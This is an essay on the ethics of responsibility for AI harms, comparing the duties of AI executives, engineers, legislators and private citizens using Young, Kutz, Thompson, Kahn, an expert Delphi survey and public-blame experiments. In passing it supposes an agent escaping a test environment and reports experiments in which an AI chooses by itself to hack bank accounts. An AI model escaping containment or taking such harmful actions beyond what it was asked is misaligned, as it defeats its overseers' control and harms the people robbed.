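Sometimes several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void. Suppose that one engineer knows that a test environment has a weak internet filter, but not that the company will use it to test an agent that is good at hacking. A colleague knows how good the agent is, but not that the filter is weak. Neither can foresee that the agent will escape the test environment, so neither deserves much blame if it does.

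The chief executive may never have heard of the filter, but he decides whether anyone has the job of making sure that these two engineers talk to each other. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson places the major responsibility for institutional failures on the people who design the institutions. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) returns to the problem in complex organisations. The chief executive could have arranged for somebody to foresee the accident, which seems a better reason for holding him responsible than the mere fact that he is at the top.

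People who work in AI also find it hard to decide who is responsible for its effects on society. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies this as one of four main challenges people face in making sense of the technology. The paper draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts.

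### Young's four grounds

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied injustices that can arise even when nobody breaks a rule. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, recounts one of her examples, working-class single mothers in American cities who are always at risk of homelessness. Zoning boards, landlords, businesses, consumers and government rules all contribute to their situation. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone who helps produce such an injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, mostly by organising with others.

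She offered four grounds for working out what each person should do. Power is how much a person can influence the process that causes the injustice, and privilege is how much they benefit from it. Interest is how much they stand to gain from changing it. Collective ability is whether they already belong to a group that can act together, such as a union or a church. Applied to AI, the four grounds look roughly like this:

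| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a frontier AI company | Can delay or release a model | Often very large shareholdings | Mixed: shares everyone's interest in survival, but may lose money | Knows the few other people in the same job, though competition law limits what they can agree |
| AI researcher | Can withhold scarce skills | High pay and often shares | Mixed, for the same reason | Has hundreds of colleagues who can sign a letter |
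| Legislator | Can write, vote for or block a bill | Sometimes donations from the industry | Wants voters' approval | Has a party, committees and staff |
| Private citizen | One vote, some time and a little money | Cheap or free AI tools | High, with little to lose from stricter rules | Depends on unions, churches and campaign groups |

Power and privilege both support the claim that the executive owes more, but interest gives the citizen a reason to act that the executive partly lacks. Young thought that even the victims of an injustice, though not to blame for it, share responsibility for ending it, because they understand it well and have the most to gain. A campaign for illustrators who have lost work to AI, for instance, is unlikely to get far if no illustrators join it.

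AI fits Young's account only in part. Kahn uses the example of a terrorist who blows up a lecture hall full of students to show when blame is easy to place. The administrator who assigned the students to that room also contributed to their deaths, but nobody would hold the administrator responsible. Kahn contrasts this with gentrification, in which many newcomers together drive up rents, though none of them individually does anything wrong.

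Some AI harms resemble the bombing more than the gentrification. If a company ignores a failed safety test and its model then helps someone make a biological weapon, we can name the people who released the model as well as the person who made the weapon. But if millions of employers and customers gradually replace human workers with AI, no single decision explains much of the result. The difference in responsibility between an executive and a citizen is therefore probably larger for accidents and misuse of a particular model than for slow changes in which nearly everybody takes part.

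Young wanted people to spend less time blaming each other, partly because blame makes them defensive. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who has a duty to act and does nothing for years surely becomes blameworthy. Kahn similarly notes that once we know which duties would have prevented a harm, we can blame the people who failed to carry them out. This seems right. An executive who signed the White House accord has a forward-looking responsibility to appoint an auditor, and if he never does, he will be to blame.

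### Taking part without making a difference

In February 1945, Allied bombers destroyed the centre of Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. Hundreds of planes took part, so almost any airman could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. The philosopher Christopher Kutz used this example in *Complicity* (2000) to argue that a person can be accountable for what a group does even if their own part made no difference. In his view, the airmen were accountable because each intentionally did his part in the raid.

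Torpman reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose that all five directors of an AI company vote to release an unsafe model, and that four votes would have been enough. No single vote made a difference, because the other four would have approved the release without it. But each vote belongs to four different groups of four votes, each just large enough to approve the release. On the definition of a cause that Torpman adopts, all five directors therefore helped cause the release. If only decisive votes carried responsibility, a board could free every member from it by making sure that each decision passed with a vote to spare.

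If Kutz is right, an engineer at an AI company has a kind of responsibility that a citizen doesn't, because the engineer intends to help build the model. This difference doesn't depend on how much either can change. A citizen who pays $20 a month to use the model may be helping to fund the work, but her purpose is to get help with her emails. An easily replaceable engineer can't escape this kind of responsibility by pointing out that the company would have hired someone else.

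But we can't use Kutz's principle to work out how much more the head of the company owes than the engineer, since both intentionally take part. For that we need Young's and Thompson's questions about power and knowledge. The principle also applies only if what the group does is harmful or wrong. Many AI researchers think they are helping to cure diseases, and would sooner compare themselves to hospital staff than to a bomber crew. Whether they are complicit depends on whether their companies expose the public to a risk that nobody has a right to impose.

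### How experts divide responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey that asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds. Each person rated only the risks they knew about.

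Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- obligation, or how far a group should lead efforts to address the risk;
- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so;
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts gave each group a single rating for each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI, whether or not they use it, received 2 or 3 for most risks. In the main results, users received at most a moderate rating. The study is less consistent about the companies that supply computing power and data. One passage describes their responsibility as comparatively low, but another rates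 both them and users as moderately to highly responsible for many risks.

The experts also rated how exposed each group is to harm, and the order was almost the reverse. Users and the affected public scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, developers typically 3 or 4, and infrastructure companies mostly 2. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that this is normal in other industries. Passengers die in plane crashes, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Strict standards and liability laws give aviation engineers a strong reason to be careful, and AI mostly lacks such rules. Peter Slattery, who worked on the study, told MIT Sloan that competition also leaves companies and governments with little incentive to slow down, so laws and treaties may become necessary.

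This study supports the claim about executives and citizens less than it may seem to. It can't show that power increases duty, because its definition of responsibility already includes capability and causal influence. An expert who thought developers had no special obligation could still have rated them highly because they were capable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive.

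The experts also rated whole groups, not individuals. A rating of 5 for developers could mean that Sam Altman has a very large responsibility, or that thousands of OpenAI employees each have a moderate one. The category of users is just as broad, ranging from criminals who clone voices to rob pensioners to people who ask a chatbot for recipes. One expert who wanted users to bear more responsibility compared AI to knives, arguing that if we held manufacturers responsible for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives.

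Only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government, so most were assigning responsibility to somebody else, though they may still be right. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values. If so, a larger survey wouldn't settle them.

### How the public assigns blame

Juries and voters also decide who is responsible, and may disagree with the experts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party was to blame and how much it had caused the losses.

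In a study by Carro and Lagnado, when a user told an AI to steal from banks, participants gave the user an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose theft by itself, the user got 50 and the AI 74. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. The person got 94 and the AI about 25. Participants blamed whoever chose to steal more than the other party, and they blamed a person who made that choice more than an AI that did.

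Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants considered the company an important cause in both versions, and their ratings of its causal role and blame didn't differ significantly between the two. If juries think the same way, a company gains little by avoiding tests that might reveal something embarrassing.

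Adding the developer made participants hold the user less responsible, especially when the user's request was harmless, but it hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Similarly, when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants could give everyone a high rating, so they weren't dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

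This could matter after a real accident, because a company might lead people to blame each human less by describing its system as a long chain of components and suppliers. The experiments don't show that this would work for an executive. They used only one kind of story, about bank theft, and the developer in it was a company with no named head.

We can't tell from these intuitions who is really responsible. Participants blamed the AI heavily when it chose to steal, but we can't fine a language model or make it repay the banks. A court that wanted to compensate the victims would have to make a person or a company pay.

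### Objections

Executives often say that competition leaves them little choice. This is a good reason not to expect any single company to halt AI development, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But an executive can still run tests, publish the results and report accidents.

The executive also has some influence over whether he remains unable to slow down. Kahn thinks that when separate actions add up to a serious harm, the people involved have a duty to help create an authority that can prevent it. An executive who says that only a law could let him slow down should therefore support such a law, and his excuse fails if his lobbyists are trying to defeat that law. Torpman adds that someone who puts himself in a position where he has no choice may be to blame for doing so. This applies best to people who already feared a race when they founded AI companies.

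It is also true that citizens choose the government, and that a government has powers no company can resist. Citizens as a whole may therefore have more power over AI than any executive, and perhaps as much responsibility. But the claim compares one executive with one citizen. Suppose that 150 million American voters together have a hundred times as much power over AI as the head of one company. The average voter then has

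100/150,000,000 = 1/1,500,000

of his power. Voters also need to organise before they can use it, while he can call a meeting this afternoon. The objection does show that it would be a mistake to infer from each citizen's small share that the public as a whole has little to answer for.

A citizen with a small share still owes something. The inefficacy argument, that one person's contribution changes nothing, is much too weak to show otherwise. Kahn's duty to organise applies to ordinary people, who should respond to what others are doing. If a campaign for an AI law already exists in a citizen's district, joining it may take two hours. If nobody has started one, she may have to do more to achieve anything, but she doesn't have to give up her job to make up for everyone who did nothing. Kahn adds a duty of restraint for urgent cases, in which people should avoid contributing to a harm if holding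 back could help prevent it before an authority is ready.

Another worry is that talking about citizens' duties excuses the companies. In the mid-2000s, the oil company BP ran advertisements that encouraged people to work out their own carbon footprints, which drew attention away from BP itself. One expert in the Delphi study warned that giving responsibility to the affected public risks "reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

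That danger is real if the duty is to use AI less or to check a chatbot's answers more carefully, but much smaller if the duty is to demand that legislators regulate the companies, because that makes it harder for executives to avoid their own responsibilities. Talking only about companies can also let the people inside them avoid responsibility. Thompson objected that collective responsibility hides the individuals who made the decision, and saying "OpenAI released the model" does the same.

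The claim that an executive bears far more responsibility than a citizen survives these objections, but some people fit neither description.

### Hard cases

A junior engineer who has been at a frontier AI company for six months can't stop a release. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson would judge even low-level officials by what an average person in their position could accomplish. An average junior engineer can report a failed test, ask what happened to the report and refuse to falsify the results. If she hides the failure, she deserves more blame for what follows than any outsider, even if the company could easily have replaced her. If she reports it and her manager releases the model anyway, the manager deserves most of the blame. Kutz would say she is still taking part if she then goes back to work on the model. That seems correct, but she owes much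 less than the manager who overruled her.

*A very rich donor.* A billionaire who made her money from supermarkets and owns no shares in AI companies could give $25 million to candidates who want stricter AI laws, as much as Greg Brockman and his wife gave to the other side. She has a lot of power to reduce the risk from AI but did nothing to create it. If power increases duty, she has a strong duty to help others, but she could reasonably spend the money on vaccines instead. An AI executive doesn't have that choice, because creating a risk gives a person a duty to deal with that risk in particular, while having money gives a more general duty to do good. The billionaire's position would be different if she had invested in AI companies and were paying to defeat the laws that would restrain them.

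Some citizens could take a more powerful job. A skilled programmer, for example, could leave her bank for a government institute that tests frontier models, at half the pay. If people with more power have greater duties, she could limit hers by staying at the bank, which seems too convenient. By comparison, a lifeguard on duty must go into rough water to save a swimmer, and a strong swimmer nearby should help if she can do so without much danger. Someone who considered becoming a lifeguard but became a baker instead has done nothing wrong.

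The programmer's responsibility is somewhere between the strong swimmer's and the baker's. She hasn't accepted the duties of the government job, so nobody can blame her for failing to carry them out. But she knows the institute needs people and she could do the work. Her reason to apply is weaker if she has children to support or would be easy to replace. In most cases it would be hard to call applying a duty, though she should at least consider it seriously.

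*An executive who believes that stopping would make things worse.* Suppose he thinks that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if his company carries on, and 12% if it stops and leaves the field to less careful rivals. If he is right, his power gives him a reason to carry on. But he may be wrong about how much good his company does. Suppose that the only other possibility is that the company's presence makes everyone race faster, so that the chance is 10% if it carries on and 9% if it stops. If *p* is the probability that his own view is correct, carrying on changes the expected risk by

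−2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p*

percentage points. Carrying on therefore lowers the risk if *p* is more than one third and raises it if *p* is less.

The executive's confidence that he passes the one-third test is poor evidence, because his fortune, his reputation and the jobs of everyone he works with depend on his believing it. If he would have felt 80% sure whatever the truth was, we learn nothing about *p* from his feeling 80% sure. He is also risking the lives of other people, most of whom never agreed to let him judge that risk. He should therefore publish his reasoning, say in advance what would make him stop, and let people who own no shares in his company see enough to tell him if he is wrong.
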